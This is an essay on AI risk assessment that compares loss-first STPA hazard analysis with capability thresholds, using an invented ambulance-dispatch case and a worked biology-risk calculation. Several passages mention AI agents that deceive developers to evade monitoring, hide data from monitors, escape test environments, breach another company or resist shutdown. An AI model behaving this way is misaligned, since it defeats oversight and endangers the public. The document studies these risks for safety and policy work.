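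Leveson and Thomas describe four ways a picture can go wrong. The feedback may be false, it may be true but misread or ignored, it may arrive late or not at all, or nobody may have designed any feedback. All four could happen in the city. The transcription software might turn "he's not breathing" into "he's now breathing". A dispatcher might read a low score as proof that a call can wait. The transcript might lag behind the caller. Nobody has arranged for the vendor to learn what happened to the patients.

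### A routine update

Suppose the vendor's other customers, none of whom run ambulances, complain that the model's scores are too high. The vendor releases a version that gives lower scores when the evidence is thin. The new version ranks any set of calls in the same order as before, so it is just as good by that measure. The city's software still uses 80 as the cut-off for the priority queue.

| Calls per day | Old version | New version |
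|---|---|---|
| Urgent, in the priority queue | 19 | 17 |
| Urgent, in the ordinary queue | 1 | 3 |
| Not urgent, in the priority queue | 30 | 10 |
| Not urgent, in the ordinary queue | 950 | 970 |
| Share in the right queue | 96.9% | 98.7% |

The vendor checks the share of calls in the right queue and finds it has improved. Meanwhile, the number of urgent calls in the wrong queue has tripled.

The dispatchers might make up for this if they were still checking the ordinary queue as carefully as they did in the first month. But under the old version only one call in 951 there was urgent, so a dispatcher who handled 100 of them in a shift would have found a misplaced one about every ten shifts. Suppose the dispatchers have gradually relaxed and now catch half of the misplaced calls instead of nine out of ten. Before the update, and before they relaxed, 0.1 urgent calls a day got past them.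 Now it is

3 × 0.5 = 1.5,

or fifteen times as many. They will probably notice eventually, but only after patients have waited.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) includes this kind of drift among seven lessons AI developers could take from Leveson's work. Safety precautions tend to weaken during normal operation, particularly when people are under pressure to save money. Dobbe argues that because the drift is predictable, organisations can watch for it through audits, investigations and reporting systems.

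Nothing in the city has broken. The model, the software and the dispatchers are all working as intended. But the vendor misunderstands how the city uses the scores, and the dispatchers' understanding of the ordinary queue was accurate last month but is now out of date. Like the accident at the English reactor, this one doesn't require a dangerous capability.

A defender of capability thresholds could reply that they were never meant to cover accidents like this one. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm on a very large scale and leaves the rest to ordinary safety work, which presumably includes an ambulance queue. So the example partly shows a difference in scope. It also can't show how common such accidents are, because its numbers are invented. It does show that a change in scores and an outdated cut-off are enough to cause deaths, and the same mechanism could occur in systems other than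 ambulance dispatch.

### Leaving attackers until last

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, propose starting security analysis from losses to the mission, rather than from who might attack a system and how, as analysts often do. In their version of STPA, called STPA-Sec, security specialists, operations staff and people who know the field work together to identify the vulnerable states that could lead to a loss, then look for ways to keep the system out of them. An attack matters because it exploits such a state, so the group spends most of its effort on the structure that lets the system enter those states.

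Starting from unacceptable losses fits Leveson's (2019) broad definition of safety as the absence of losses, including those caused on purpose. In *Introduction to STPA*, Thomas (2020) lists losses for military aircraft, including deaths among non-hostile forces, mission failure and leaks of sensitive information. Thomas asks whether this is a safety list or a security list, and it could be either.

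The handbook's procedure introduces attackers only at the fourth step, as one more possible cause. In one of its scenarios, an aircraft has landed but doesn't brake because its brake computer receives too low a wheel speed. The wheels may be sliding on a wet runway, or an attacker may be faking the signal. In the city, a caller might learn which phrases push a score above 80 and use them to jump the queue. This would create the same hazard as a busy night, and an alarm that sounds after two minutes would help in both cases.

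A team that starts from unacceptable losses can begin protecting against them without first predicting every attacker. An analyst who began with a list of attackers would also have missed the routine update, since nobody attacked. But unlike hazards such as wet runways, attackers look for the weakest point and change their methods when one fails. Someone still has to work out what a capable attacker could do, and testing for dangerous capabilities is quite good at that. It is even less clear whether the method works when the AI model itself behaves like an attacker.

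### Bringing the argument to AI

Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, complains that AI safety research has concentrated on the model: its data, its objective and the task it performs. He uses a 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, to show what this leaves out. A Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a truck crossing the highway, and its driver, Joshua Brown, was killed. US investigators found that the car's control system was not designed to identify a crossing truck, and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. A better vision system would be one remedy, but Dobbe points out that the company could also restrict the vision system to conditions in which its mistakes would not be dangerous, and that it needed to keep drivers paying attention.

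Dobbe's most serious example is a childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. An automated risk-classification system played a part. Many families fell deep into debt or lost their homes, and some people died by suicide. Dobbe argues that the system's designers considered who might be cheating but not what a false accusation does to a family. Had they considered that harm, they would have seen the need for safeguards such as a proper way to appeal.

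This is a persuasive diagnosis but less persuasive evidence for the method, because Dobbe already knew what had gone wrong. An agency that cared only about fraud could have gone through all four steps with "the state loses money" as its only loss. Dobbe himself warns that system safety methods can reinforce existing power relationships, and he wants the people most at risk to have a say in the analysis. He also calls it naive to expect these methods to transfer easily to AI, because AI's flexibility makes it hard to state what a system must never do. But he thinks the attempt can still help people decide whether to use AI for a task at all.

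In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) begins by disputing how AI researchers use the word "safety". They often treat it as a matter of alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals and values that people want it to. Khlaaf replies that engineers would call this a requirement. Safety concerns the harm a system might do even while it meets its requirements. In the invented city, for example, the vendor's model met its customers' requirement that it exaggerate less.

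Khlaaf also rejects FMEA and fault trees for AI. Engineers developed them for hardware, whose parts fail randomly at measurable rates. Software fails systematically, because a design flaw produces the same problem whenever the same conditions recur. Machine learning adds a further difficulty because developers design how a model learns but not what it will learn.

Khlaaf only partly supports Leveson's approach, however. She mentions STPA as one of several additional techniques, but her main proposal is to define the conditions under which a system is meant to work. She calls these conditions the **operational design domain**, a term borrowed from self-driving cars, where the domain might be motorways in clear weather. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. Similarly, Khlaaf wants a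 separate risk assessment for each use of a general-purpose model, and considers the risks impossible to assess otherwise. That would suit the city, which has one use in mind, but would be much less helpful to a vendor deciding whether to release a model with thousands of uses.

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three AI systems: the sepsis warning, an algorithm that doses insulin for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the steps carried over but needed some adaptation. The losses they considered went beyond death and injury to include patients' privacy, artists' creativity and the diversity of the generated images. They also added a type of loss scenario in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards, much as in the city. They argue that STPA's users do not usually consider such scenarios because they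 have mostly applied the method to systems whose abilities stay fixed.

The sepsis case shows why they prefer to analyse the whole system. Someone who audited the warning algorithm alone could find its accuracy acceptable, and a baby could still die because a doctor trusted it too much or misunderstood it. But the same researchers adapted STPA, applied it and judged the results, without comparing it with another method. Their study shows that people can use STPA on AI systems, but not that they would find more with it than with another method.

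Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examines the safety frameworks of the companies that build the most capable models. The frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but Mylius finds that none describes a systematic method for identifying hazards. That makes it hard for a company to show that it hasn't missed something important. Mylius tried STPA on an AI agent working inside an AI company, and suggests using it alongside capability thresholds rather than in place of them. He acknowledges that another systematic method might have found the same problems. Dobbe (2025) continues his criticism from the same system safety perspective in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report.

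### What the starting point itself contributes

Advocates of STPA claim that it gives the analyst a short list to start from, finds hazards that can arise without anything failing, includes people and organisations in the analysis, and links every safeguard to a loss. Leveson and Thomas add that it has found more hazards than older methods in every comparison, but the strength of this evidence depends on how good the comparisons were.

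The accident model is the main reason the analysis can find hazards that involve no failure and can include people. Starting from a loss such as "people die" also helps, because it does not direct attention to any one part of the system, whereas a list of the AI model's abilities directs attention to the AI model.

A more distinctive advantage is that the list of losses is short. Paramedics, patients and city councillors could read the three losses and say what was missing, but few of them could do the same with a table of the model's commands. Rismani and colleagues make a modest version of this claim, saying that putting losses first can't force analysts to be thorough but does make an omission visible and so open to challenge.

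The list doesn't stay short for long. Four of the five entries in the city's control structure can give commands. If each has four commands, and the analyst asks four questions about each, there are

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

boxes to consider. With three loss scenarios for each box, the analyst has 192 to write, for a fairly simple system. Mylius accepts that people see STPA as heavy on process, and suggests starting with the losses that matter most and following only the commands that could lead to them.

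The links between the steps, which engineers call traceability, make this possible. Suppose the city decides to replay last month's urgent calls through every new version of the model before using it. The recorded reason is that an update could lower the scores, which could put an urgent call in the wrong queue, where it could wait more than two minutes and somebody could die. If a new manager wants to drop the replay to save money, they can look up what it was for. If the city changes the cut-off from 80 to 70, the analyst can find every safeguard that depended on the old number.

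Frontier safety frameworks already do some of this. OpenAI, for example, has a threat model that connects each capability it tracks to a severe harm. STPA's links also include the people and organisations in between, so they can show who could have prevented the harm. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a misdiagnosis involving the sepsis warning. An investigator could trace it to a gap in the data, a weakness in the model, a doctor who misunderstood the warning, or some combination of these, and would know which team had to act.

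Even complete links show only why a safeguard exists. The city would still have to find out whether it works, including whether anyone responds to the two-minute alarm at four in the morning.

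## The case for using losses to set limits and capabilities to give warning

Developers can't test a new model for a loss, and a score on a hacking test doesn't show how much harm would follow. Some researchers therefore use losses to set the limit on acceptable risk, and capabilities to warn that a model is approaching it. Similarly, drink-driving law aims to prevent deaths, but the police measure alcohol, which they can do before anyone crashes.

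### From a tolerated harm to a warning sign

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) set out this approach in detail in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Most of them work at SaferAI, a research organisation that wants AI companies to manage risk as other dangerous industries do.

The developer begins with a **risk tolerance**, a level of risk it must not exceed. The tolerance is preferably a severity and a probability over some period, such as less than a 1% chance a year of $500 million in damage. If the severity is hard to quantify, the developer can instead describe an event and limit its probability. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the figure, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for failures that would stop an aircraft from flying and landing safely. Its limit is one such failure per billion flight hours, or about one every 114,000 years of continuous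 flying. They argue that AI developers already have a tolerance, implied by the safeguards they choose, but that outsiders can't tell what it is.

The developer then models the paths to harm. Campos and colleagues recommend combining fault trees with event trees, which start from one event and branch into what might happen next. This produces scenarios with steps small enough for experts to estimate, such as a criminal group using a model to find a flaw in a company's software.

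From these scenarios the developer derives pairs of measurements. A **key risk indicator** is a warning sign, usually a test of what the model can do. A **key control indicator** measures how well the safeguards work. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, must have a specified level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Fixing any two of the tolerance, the warning sign and the safeguard determines the third. If the developer can't reach the required safeguard, it must pause development.

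Most of this work can happen before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to cut corners. During training, the developer still has to measure the indicators. Although the approach starts from a loss, it also needs some forward search, so the developer has to let testers probe the model without a fixed list of dangers. Campos and colleagues include this open-ended testing because a new ability can invalidate the scenarios. For example, once models could take in very long documents, they could help with biology they had not learned in training.

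### A worked threshold

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also from SaferAI, quantify the modelling step. They estimate how many people might attempt an attack, how often each would try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm each success would cause. They break the chance of success into stages and estimate everything with and without AI.

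The following example uses the same structure, but all its numbers are invented. Suppose society will let an AI model add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Without AI, there are ten attempts a year. Each must get through three stages: obtaining materials, which 5% manage, making the pathogen in a laboratory, which 20% of those manage, and releasing it effectively, which 20% of those manage. An attempt therefore succeeds with a chance of

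0.05 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.002.

One successful attack in ten kills more than 1,000 people, so the yearly chance without AI is about

10 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.002,

or 2 in 1,000.

Now suppose the model helps only with the laboratory stage and raises the success rate there by r. The added yearly chance is

10 × 0.05 × r × 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.01r.

This reaches the limit of 0.001 when r is 0.10, so the capability threshold should be set where the model's help raises laboratory success from 20% to 30%.

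A developer could test for that with a harmless organism. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 290 people with the model and 290 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The same rise increases the whole attack's chance of success from 0.2% to 0.3%, and detecting that would take about 39,000 people in each group, if anyone were willing to run such a trial. The scenario is useful because a developer can use it to derive a testable limit from an untestable one.

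It also shows how good the safeguards must be. If a later model raised laboratory success to 60%, the 40-point rise would add 4 in 1,000 to the yearly chance, four times the limit. The developer would have to stop the model from helping in at least three out of four attempts.

### How far the threshold moves

The ten-point threshold looks precise, but it rests on guesses. The table changes one guess at a time.

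| Uncertain estimate | Range | Rise in laboratory success that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2 to 50 | 50 points down to 2 |
| Chance of passing the other two stages | 0.5% to 2% | 20 points down to 5 |
| Share of successful attacks that kill more than 1,000 | 5% to 20% | 20 points down to 5 |
| All three together | Lowest to highest | 200 points down to 0.5 |

No model could cross the threshold under the most optimistic estimates, because that would require a rise of 200 points, which is impossible. But under the most pessimistic estimates, a model that made almost no difference would cross it.

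The three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. Murray and colleagues account for this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws each estimate at random from its range and records the result. If each range in the table covers 90% of the possibilities, the errors are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low, then 90% of the resulting thresholds fall between about 1.5 and 66 points.

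The uncertainty is also a reason to set the threshold lower, so that the warning comes earlier. High estimates raise the average more than low ones reduce it, so the average added risk from a ten-point rise is nearly double the limit. A developer who wanted to keep the average within the limit would set the threshold at about five points.

Real experts disagree in much the same places. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack and asked nine specialists to estimate AI's effect on one of them. The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities of success. They also disagreed more as the tasks the AI could do became harder, which is unfortunate because thresholds are meant for the more capable AI models. Murray and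 colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

Their results point to another problem with the biology example, which assumes that the model changes only the success rate. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, but no single factor was mainly responsible. If the model also persuaded ten more people to try, and they were as able as the first ten, the yearly chance would rise by 2 in 1,000, which is twice the limit. The laboratory trial would not detect this increase because no one's success rate would change. Campos and colleagues partly allow for this by telling developers to watch outside indicators too, such as how much criminals use AI.

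### Should the estimate or the test decide?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that estimates of harm are too unreliable to determine whether a company may release a model. It recommends using a limit on risk to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds. The limit can also inform a release decision directly, but should not determine it. If the estimates improve, the limit could carry more weight.

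Koessler and colleagues still see several reasons to set the limit. Measuring risk in deaths and dollars lets a company check that it isn't tolerating far more risk from hacking than from biology. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk a finished model poses is acceptable. They observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause great harm, without asking how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for instance when attackers have no access to the model.

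They consider the unreliability of the estimates the main drawback, but they also worry that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. In the biology example, a company that wanted a higher threshold could lower its guess for the number of attempts from ten to five, which would double the threshold to 20 points. Nobody could easily refute the lower guess. A test result is harder to adjust in this way, though a company could still choose an easy test.

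*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to describe what AI risk modeling still lacks. Most current risk models treat their estimates as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others, and ten estimates have 45 pairs that might be related. The baseline of a world without AI is also disappearing, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways that investigators can't see.

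Jackson and colleagues compare the SaferAI method with one that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that influence it. The network can include defences and update its estimates when new evidence arrives. But it needs many numbers, because a factor with ten yes-or-no causes has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to consider. In its standard form it also can't represent feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

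They also describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues in which the analyst works forward from a system's abilities, knowledge and access to possible harms, and backward from kinds of harm to whatever would make them possible. The method gives broad bands of risk instead of exact probabilities, which seems sensible given how far the threshold moved in the table.

Even rough estimates can help companies decide what to test for. For GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of experts to suppose that AI which helps people write destructive, self-spreading software was widely available. The median estimate of the chance of at least one such attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Halstead and Righetti took this as initial grounds for companies to test whether their models can give that help. Van der Merwe's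 study of the US power grid, which appears on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, starts from the loss. A catastrophic attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, some 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. A tester who knows that can ask what a model would need to be able to do to cause a blackout that large, which is more useful than asking whether it can hack.

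### Rules that already use both

Company policies and laws already combine losses with capabilities, though they rarely include a tolerated probability.

| Rule | Loss | Abilities, behaviours or risks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
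| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; cyberattacks or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; evading the control of the developer or user |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | No set number of casualties or amount of damage | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation |

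OpenAI uses severe harm to choose which capabilities to track, but it doesn't calculate a threshold from a maximum acceptable yearly chance of that harm. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its own leaders decide what is sufficient.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses much lower figures. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's casualty figure is about 40 times the law's, and its damage figure is at least 200 times as high. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under the law but would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework unless it also caused enormous economic damage. Capability thresholds that are sensible for a company's own definition of harm could therefore be too high for the law's.

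The law's definition also requires more than a large enough loss. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to the loss. The loss must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the three things in the table. Suppose the invented city's ambulance model put urgent calls in the wrong queue and 60 people died over several months. These deaths would not meet the definition, because they did not come from a single incident and the model did none of the three things. Legislators who started only from the number of deaths would have had no reason to exclude them.

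The law then requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they use the results to choose safeguards. This is close to the sequence that Campos and colleagues recommend, but the law sets no tolerated probability. It does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as material, so foreseeable risks of one in ten and one in a million could both fall under the definition.

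Companies can sign the EU Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to keep the risks in the table at an acceptable level, and to model and estimate them using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the Code. The framework covers the Code's four risks.

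### Near misses

A loss is a reasonable place to set a limit, but it makes a poor trigger for reporting. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The text in AGORA lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
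- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

Only the last category can occur without harm. Any other **near miss**, an unplanned event that caused no loss but could have under other conditions, goes unreported unless the company volunteers it. In 2026, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The fourth category doesn't obviously help in such cases, because it concerns a model deceiving its own developer, which a break-in at another company need not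 involve.

OpenAI notified the EU. The law firm BCLP summarises the EU's reporting deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A breach can be serious without injuring anyone, so requiring companies to report breaches can reveal an incident earlier.

When losses are rare, waiting for them means missing many earlier incidents. If one breach in 100 led to a death, a reporting rule triggered by deaths would miss an average of 99 breaches before the first report. This is especially awkward for SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy, and says California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

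None of this is an argument against loss-first analysis, which identifies hazards before any loss has happened. In the invented city, an urgent call that waits three minutes is a hazard even if the patient recovers. A rule triggered by hazards would count that call, while one triggered by deaths would not. Similarly, an agent that gets out of its test environment has entered a dangerous state, whatever it does next.

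GovAI recommends making companies report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of the serious ones. Regulators would then need a definition of a near miss that doesn't call for a report every time a model misbehaves. They could start from a list of hazards agreed in advance.

### Bringing the two together in a safety case

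Mylius suggests using STPA to check what capability thresholds and model tests cover. His trial analysis shows how STPA and capability analysis can inform each other. It took its hazards from an existing threat model of what an AI agent might do, such as hide sensitive data in output that looks harmless.

An analyst who traced the causes of that hazard would find that it can occur only if the agent can encode data in a way the monitor can't detect. The developer can then test for this ability, and may discover that no existing threshold covers it. If a later model shows the ability, every loss scenario that relied on the monitor reading the output correctly is out of date, and the analyst has to revisit it.

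A developer can bring the results together in a safety case. For the biology example, the main claim would be that releasing the model adds no more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack. Supporting it would take several other claims:

- The analysts have found the main routes to such an attack.
- The model raises laboratory success by no more than the threshold, or the safeguards stop enough of its help.
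- The model has not greatly increased the number of attempts.

Capability tests support the second claim but provide little evidence for the others. The first depends on a systematic search for hazards, because a safety case covers only the hazards its writers thought of. Mylius found no company describing such a search. Murray and colleagues likewise see their risk models as evidence that a developer has identified and estimated all the key hazards.

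Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, warn against using a safety case as a substitute for risk modeling. People who write safety cases argue for a particular conclusion and don't usually set out to map every path to harm or estimate its likelihood. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as one input to a risk model, and want the risk model to provide evidence for the safety case.

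A safety case with many parts also needs very strong evidence for each of them. If it depends on 20 independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, its confidence that all are true is only

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82,

or 82%. Mylius cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who doubts that AI companies will produce safety cases that justify high confidence, partly because it is so hard to secure the models and to rule out scheming. Mylius replies that the loss scenarios would still be useful to a company that released a model without one, because it would have a better idea of the risks it was taking.

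## Whether a list of losses leaves out less than a list of capabilities

The biology safety case needs evidence that the analysts have found the main routes to an attack. Advocates of starting from losses think they can supply better evidence of this, because a list of capabilities leaves out every danger that comes from an unlisted capability, whereas "people die" includes every route to a death. Capability lists do leave dangers out, and developers make many of these omissions on purpose. Whether a list of losses leaves out less depends on what the analyst does after writing it.

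### What the five tests exclude

OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Each test can exclude a different kind of hazard.

The plausibility test excludes dangers that people suspect but can't yet explain. One is a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown. OpenAI considers its threat model for this too immature, so it keeps the ability on its secondary list for further research.

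Requiring a measurable capability excludes harms that depend mostly on how people use a model. In the invented city, someone who tested only the model would have called the vendor's update an improvement, although it tripled the number of urgent calls in the wrong queue.

The severity test can exclude harms that are small each time but happen often. Suppose one in 50 of the urgent calls that get past the city's dispatchers ends in a death. At 1.5 such calls a day, the yearly toll is

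1.5 × 365 / 50 ≈ 11.

If 200 cities had the same problem, about 2,200 people would die each year, which is enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But each city would have only 11 deaths, and scoring phone calls is such an ordinary ability that someone looking for catastrophes would have little reason to add up the deaths.

The result of the "net new" test depends on how the analyst describes the harm. Ambulances have always reached some patients too late, so these deaths might not count as new. But the test also considers scale and cost, so an analyst who described the harm as one ranking error in 200 cities at once could argue that it was new. One person with a laptop defrauding ten million people would also be new, even though fraud is old.

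The last test excludes slow harms that people could still reverse, such as doctors losing skills because they rely on a model's diagnoses. It would include slow harms that nobody can reverse, but the two kinds can look alike early on, when a developer could most easily act.

A risk has to pass all five tests. If each test independently let through 80% of the serious hazards, the share that passed them all would be

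0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

or about a third. The real tests overlap, so the share could well be higher, but even fairly lenient tests can exclude a lot when a developer applies five of them.

### Why persuasion left the list

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and stopped assessing models before release for the risk that they could manipulate people, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but did not say which criteria it failed to meet.

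Measurability and severity seem the most likely. A safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that the risk was hard to evaluate before release and more amorphous than the risk of a chemical or cyber attack. OpenAI defines severe harm in terms of deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A propaganda campaign that changed the result of an election might cause none of these, or none that anyone could prove.

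An analyst who started from losses and consulted voters would probably have listed "people cannot freely choose their government" as a loss. Persuasion by AI would then be one possible cause, along with forged recordings and tampered voting machines. Persuasion would stay in the analysis even if nobody had a good test for it.

Some critics thought OpenAI had made a mistake. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision "ignores context", because persuasion could be extremely dangerous to children or to people under authoritarian governments. Her objection applies to any assessment of a model's abilities that doesn't consider who will use it.

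OpenAI can reply that it excluded persuasion deliberately and dealt with it elsewhere. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and covers manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework. It also studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being, and has supported state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. It argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

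This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI overlooked persuasion, but it doesn't show that the other policies protect people equally well. OpenAI can hold back a model because of a tracked capability, but it enforces its usage policies mainly after release, against customers who break them. That does little for someone harmed in a conversation that broke no rule.

The reply also means that a fair comparison would match a list of losses against all of a developer's policies, not just its list of tracked capabilities. Even if each policy is sensible, together they may miss some harm. An auditor could look for such gaps by asking which policy is meant to prevent each loss on the list. The developer could run the same check without giving up its capability thresholds.

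### Counting the combinations

Some dangers require several abilities at once. A model that can find software flaws is more dangerous if it can also work for days without direction. Ten capabilities can form

10 × 9 / 2 = 45

pairs and

2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

sets of one or more. No developer is going to write a threat model for each set.

OpenAI does consider some combinations of capabilities, such as hacking and long unsupervised work in its cybersecurity threat model. If a model with High capability in any tracked area can also undermine its safeguards, OpenAI requires the argument for those safeguards to remain sound despite that ability.

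Testers don't need to go through the 1,023 sets one at a time either, because a model can use all its abilities on any task. Asking it to carry out a complete cyberattack tests many combinations at once. Combinations that include ordinary abilities are harder to anticipate. If the model also has 20 ordinary abilities, such as writing polite emails, only 45 of the 435 possible pairs consist entirely of abilities on the list.

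An analyst using STPA seems to have much less to check. Suppose the control structure contains 25 control actions, the commands that one part of the system can give another. With four questions about each, there are

25 × 4 = 100

items to consider, which is a manageable number. It would be wrong to conclude that STPA covers more ground with a tenth of the work, however, because 1,023 is a count of combinations and 100 is a count of commands taken one at a time. The 25 commands form 300 pairs. If either command in a pair can go wrong in four ways, there are

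300 × 4 × 4 = 4,800

possibilities. STPA analysts avoid going through these by describing the circumstances that make each command unsafe, including what other controllers are doing. They rely on the control structure to tell them which circumstances matter.

The 100 items also grow in number when the analyst asks how each could come about. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, derived about 250 loss scenarios from seven control actions. At the same rate, 25 control actions would produce nearly 900 scenarios, not far below the 1,023 sets of capabilities.

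The number of items is limited only because the analyst treats the control structure as complete. If the structure leaves out a command, which is an easy mistake to make, the analyst never asks the four questions about it. The invented city's control structure leaves out whoever sets the cut-off for the priority queue, even though the outdated cut-off made the update dangerous. If the analyst had included that person, the first of the four questions would have been what happens if they don't change the cut-off.

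### Complete but vague

A sceptic could say that "people die" is complete only because it is vague. A list of capabilities with the single entry "the model can do something dangerous" would be equally complete. The analyst still has to work out the hazards, the control structure and the loss scenarios, and can leave something out of any of them. The city's list of losses includes every death that the outdated cut-off could cause, but the control structure still left out the cut-off.

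Mylius's trial analysis has a similar gap between its losses and its hazards. It concentrates on the unauthorised loss of intellectual property, which either a dishonest employee or an AI agent could cause. But Mylius gives four of the 18 hazards as examples, and all four are things the agent might do. Mylius chose this scope to demonstrate the method, but it still shows that an analyst can start from a broad loss and examine only a narrow set of causes.

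Advocates of STPA can reply that gaps are easier to find in an explicit analysis. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. They say methods such as STPA are meant to make the analyst's judgements open to audit, and can't eliminate them. A dispatcher who read the city's control structure could ask who sets the cut-off, but would have nothing so specific to question if the vendor said only that it had held a workshop on risks.

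The reply is right about explicit analysis, but a list of capabilities can be explicit too. Critics were already objecting to the removal of persuasion the day after the date on OpenAI's new framework, because OpenAI had published a short list and explained what had changed. The reasoning was harder to check because OpenAI didn't say which test persuasion had failed. An analysis that linked its steps as STPA does should have recorded the reason.

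An analyst is more likely to leave something out of a list of 900 loss scenarios than out of a short list of losses. Few outsiders would read all 900 closely enough to notice that one was missing.

### Whose losses are they?

An analyst also has to decide whose losses to include. In Mylius's trial, all six losses fall on the AI company: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the capacity to operate. Mylius notes that a full analysis might include other stakeholders' losses, such as harm to national security. Carlucci and colleagues also list six losses from the developer's point of view, including the loss of human control over the company's own infrastructure or code.

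Lists of a developer's own losses leave out harms to the public that don't also hurt the developer. Suppose an AI agent does $100 million of damage to other businesses in each incident, and investigators trace one incident in ten to the developer, which then pays for all the damage from that incident. The developer loses an average of $10 million per incident, a tenth of the damage. Its reputation also suffers only if people find out, so an analyst who considered only the developer's losses could come to see secrecy as a safeguard.

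The choice of losses can also change which commands count as unsafe. Mylius's examples of unsafe control actions include shutting the agent down when it hasn't leaked anything, and leaving it off for too long after an investigation. Calling both unsafe makes sense for a company that counts lost research as a loss. The public loses very little from an unnecessary shutdown, but a late one could be disastrous.

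Carlucci and colleagues concede that the developer's perspective "appears to understate the stakes". They keep to it because they regard society as a separate, higher-level system. They argue that mixing the two would blur the system boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements that anyone could act on. They have a point, since a developer can change how it reviews code but can't redesign the labour market. Many safeguards also protect both the developer and society. If an agent can't smuggle out a model's weights, the company keeps its property and criminals don't get the model. The analysis is most likely to miss harms that cost the company nothing or even make it money, such as the effects of a popular product that is bad for its users.

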